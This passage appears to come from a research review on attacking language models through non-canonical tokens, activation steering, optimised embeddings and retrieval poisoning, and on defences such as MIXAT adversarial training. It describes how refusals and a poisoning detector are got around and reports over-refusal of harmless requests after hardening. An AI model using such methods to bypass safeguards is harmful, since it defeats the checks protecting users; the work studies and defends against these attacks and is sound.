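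Models usually train only on canonical token sequences, so other sequences can make them less accurate. When Steger and colleagues split test text into tokens at random, accuracy fell by 29.8% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on puzzles about the letters in words. The loss depends on the task, and an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on the puzzles but only from 81.4% to 80.2% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Fine-tuning the smaller model on randomly split text made its accuracy almost independent of the splits.

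A service that accepts token IDs can detect non-canonical sequences exactly by converting the tokens to text, tokenising the text again and comparing the two sequences. The check should cover only what the user sent, because a model generates its output one token at a time and may produce non-canonical sequences too.

### Why steering leaves the reachable set

*Activation steering* adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations at one layer:

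$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i},\, \tilde s_i;\, \Theta) + \lambda v$$

F uses the model's parameters Θ to compute the activation at position i from the earlier activations and the current token s̃ᵢ. Researchers usually obtain v by averaging activations over prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average over prompts that don't.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces steered activations. It builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

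The proof compares the steered activation for one prompt with the ordinary activation for another. Let g(Θ) be the squared distance between them. If the network uses smooth components, g is *real-analytic*, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, θ² − 2 is zero only at √2 and −√2, and a θ drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either.

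One setting of the parameters for which g is above zero is therefore enough, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. When the two activations are at different positions i and k, they set all the parameters to zero except two position embeddings. The activations then depend only on the length of the prompt. They coincide only if every prompt in one of the averaged sets has length k and every prompt in the other has length i, which the proof's assumptions rule out.

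Training starts from random parameters, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't move them into a set of zero volume. The probability that a given pair of prompts produces the same activation is therefore zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that at least one pair does so is also zero.

The result covers steering vectors that are random or computed from averages. An attacker can also choose v to be exactly the difference between a steered and a natural activation. This forces a match at one position, but the two sequences almost surely differ at the next.

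"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial parameters, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out a match in a particular trained model. It also assumes a smooth activation function such as GELU, a finite number of training steps, and at least two prompts in each averaged set. The prompts in a set must not all have the same length or share a token at any position.

Chat systems usually don't meet that last condition, because they wrap every prompt in the same template. But a weaker condition seems to be enough for the proof. When the compared prompts end in different tokens and the prompts in both averaged sets end in the same template token, that token's embedding cancels out in the subtraction, and g is still above zero.

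### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models with up to about a billion parameters. They used one steering vector that affects refusals and one that affects the model's persona, with ten prompts for each. They searched with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, and moves on to the next position.

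SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time. This is stronger evidence than most failed searches because nothing comes before the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there rules out every prompt that would have to match from its first position. The search doesn't rule out longer prompts that match only after some extra text, which are far too numerous to try.

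A few of the longer prompts made the Llama model answer much as it did under steering. But as more of the answers came to resemble the steered ones, the activations moved farther from the steered activations. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word on request, and the activations still didn't match. A prompt can therefore cause the same behaviour as steering, but through different activations.

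### Rounding and closeness

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose an activation has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, and the vocabulary has 2¹⁷ tokens. Each position then has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible activations. There are more possible prompts of 1,928 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation. The proof relies on exact injectivity, which is impossible for such a model if it accepts prompts that long.

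Coarser rounding, or *quantisation*, makes different prompts more likely to produce the same activations. In large samples of prompts, von Strauss found no such matches at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number with 4-bit activations.

Steered activations are still hard to reach with a prompt. Each position in a steered sequence adds 32,768 bits to match, while each extra token adds only 17 bits of choice. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a four-bit integer (INT4) version of the Llama model and again found no match. This result supports their conclusion for one small model but doesn't extend the theorem.

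To judge a threat, it matters more how close a prompt can come to a steered activation than whether it can match it exactly. Suppose an activation is a single number, prompts can produce only 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, and the model refuses a request whenever the number is below 0.5. Steering moves the number from 0.20 to 0.5536. No prompt produces 0.5536, but one that produces 0.55 also prevents the refusal. The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come.

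An activation that is close to a natural one can still make a model behave unnaturally. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but some changes to the activations switched them on. By removing the pathways, they could tell which successful changes had depended on them.

They then tested whether distance from the nearest natural activation could identify the changes that worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the score was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so these changes tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the score never exceeded 0.62.

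### From vectors back to tokens

An attacker who finds a useful embedding but can send only text has to replace it with tokens. The obvious method is to take the token t whose embedding e(t) is nearest to the optimised vector u:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t \in V} \lVert u - e(t) \rVert_2$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised embeddings that reliably changed how a model reasoned. The effect consistently disappeared when they replaced the embeddings with those of the nearest tokens. They explain that the nearest token is often too far away to preserve the effect. For example, the effect might survive only within a distance of 0.3 when the nearest token is 0.8 away. Adding noise or projecting repeatedly during the optimisation didn't fully solve the problem.

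As with PGD's repaired botnet records, a search that considers only real tokens from the start may still succeed.

Such a search can be hard. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) considers an attacker who changes a limited number of tokens in a passage to give its vector a chosen similarity to a query in a retrieval system. Gowda argues that this problem is NP-hard for piecewise-linear encoders, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the attacker may choose any vector, the problem is easy within one *activation region*, where the encoder behaves like a linear function.

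Suppose an encoder adds up one number per token, the available numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the target is 17. An attacker who can use fractions of a token can reach the target by taking 3.4 times the 5. But no combination of whole tokens, each used at most once, adds up to 17. With thousands of tokens, checking whether any combination reaches the target could take a very long time.

Gowda's proof starts from a known hard problem about integer combinations of vectors, but its construction allows each vector to be used at most once. That restricted problem is also hard in general, so the conclusion is probably still correct.

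NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and an attacker needs only one passage that works. In Gowda's own tests, replacing about four or five words per passage with synonyms evaded the proposed detector 80% to 100% of the time, and the system still retrieved the passages.

### What the attacker can access

Someone who can only send text can't submit a non-canonical token sequence, an embedding that belongs to no token, or a steered activation. An interface that accepts token IDs allows non-canonical sequences, and one that accepts embeddings also allows embeddings that belong to no token. Someone who holds the weights and runs the model can do all three, so a steering attack is realisable for them even if no prompt produces the same activation.

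Prompts can't produce some activations because they are limited to tokens, while the network itself accepts almost any input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective over continuous inputs, meaning that for any given output, some list of input vectors produces it. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to find those vectors or guarantee that they belong to tokens.

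Many models accept images as well as text, and convert the images into vectors that need not match any token's embedding. A user who can upload an image can therefore supply some vectors that no text produces, but only those that the image encoder can output.

### Training on changed embeddings

*Continuous adversarial training* makes small, bounded changes to the embeddings of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less compute than searching for adversarial text. The usual argument for training on a larger set applies only if the set includes the prompts that attackers send, and a reworded request can have embeddings far from those of the original and so fall outside the set.

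*MIXAT* (2025) therefore combines the two approaches. It changes the embeddings of harmful requests in every training batch, and in about half of the batches it rewords the requests first.

The evaluation used 40 harmful requests, sent both directly and with six kinds of text attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, then the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

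| Model | Measure | No hardening | Changed embeddings | Reworded requests | MIXAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Attack succeeded | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| | Harmless answered | 98.8% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Attack succeeded | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| | Harmless answered | 98.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attack succeeded | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
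| | Harmless answered | 99.2% | 52.4% | 71.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Attack succeeded | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |
| | Harmless answered | 98.8% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 47.2% |

Changed embeddings alone gave some protection against real text, but on two of the models they stopped attacks on only three more of the 40 requests. The combination did far better than either part. With 40 requests, the 15% for Zephyr could be anywhere from 7% to 29%, which is still well below the 67.5% for changed embeddings. (The running text of the paper gives 12.5% for Zephyr, a difference of one request. Its summary promises rates below 20%, which the Llama model misses.)

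After MIXAT training, the smaller Qwen model refused about 60% of harmless requests. Training on reworded requests alone caused far fewer refusals, so the changed embeddings probably caused most of them. Like a traffic detector trained on impossible records, such a model may reject harmless inputs that are close to harmful ones. More refusal can't explain all of the gain in resistance to attacks, though, because the Zephyr model trained with MIXAT resisted more attacks than the one trained on changed embeddings alone and also answered more harmless requests.

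### What steering tests say about prompts

A model that behaves well throughout a region of activations also behaves well under every prompt whose activations lie in that region. This is the reason to test with changed activations, as well as to train on a larger set. Such a stress test is conservative, and its result also covers any changes that someone who steals the weights makes within that region.

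A test with one vector at one layer and a few strengths covers very little of such a region. If steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, a prompt still might, because prompts affect activations differently. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how instructions in a prompt change activations while the model writes its answer. The changes were strong at some tokens and barely noticeable at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained a steering method to imitate prompts by choosing a strength for each token, and it outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

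The objection to testing a model by changing its embeddings or activations directly is that these tests can succeed in ways that no prompt could. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common ways of changing activations often produce unnatural ones. Suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, and averaging the two original points gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside it.

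*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural ones, in this example the circle. In similar experiments, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that this kept the model's predictions closer to the intended ones than straight-line steering did. But the surface is continuous, so most points on it are still activations that no prompt produces. Such an activation may be support-consistent without being reconstructable, in the terms El-Mahmoud and colleagues use for network traffic.

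It is unclear how often unnatural activations mislead a test. When Liu and Chen optimised changes on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on parts of the network working outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did in one test that blocked the directions normally carrying the answer. Their method can miss pathways in which each part stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

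Steering and text attacks can give very different results on the same model. Mishra and colleagues got a Llama-3-8B model trained on changed activations to answer 91% of 572 harmful requests by steering it, but none with a simple text attack. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so the 91% may include useless replies.

The 0% isn't reliable evidence of safety either. *MIXAT* also tested a published Llama-3-8B model with this type of training, possibly the same one, and for 40% of the 40 requests, at least one text attempt succeeded. If the models are comparable, steering greatly overstated the risk from text and the single text attack greatly understated it.

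A developer who releases the weights should therefore treat the 91% as a direct measure of risk. If users can send only text, a successful steering test is a reason to search harder for prompts with the same effect. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the success rates for steering and for prompts separately.
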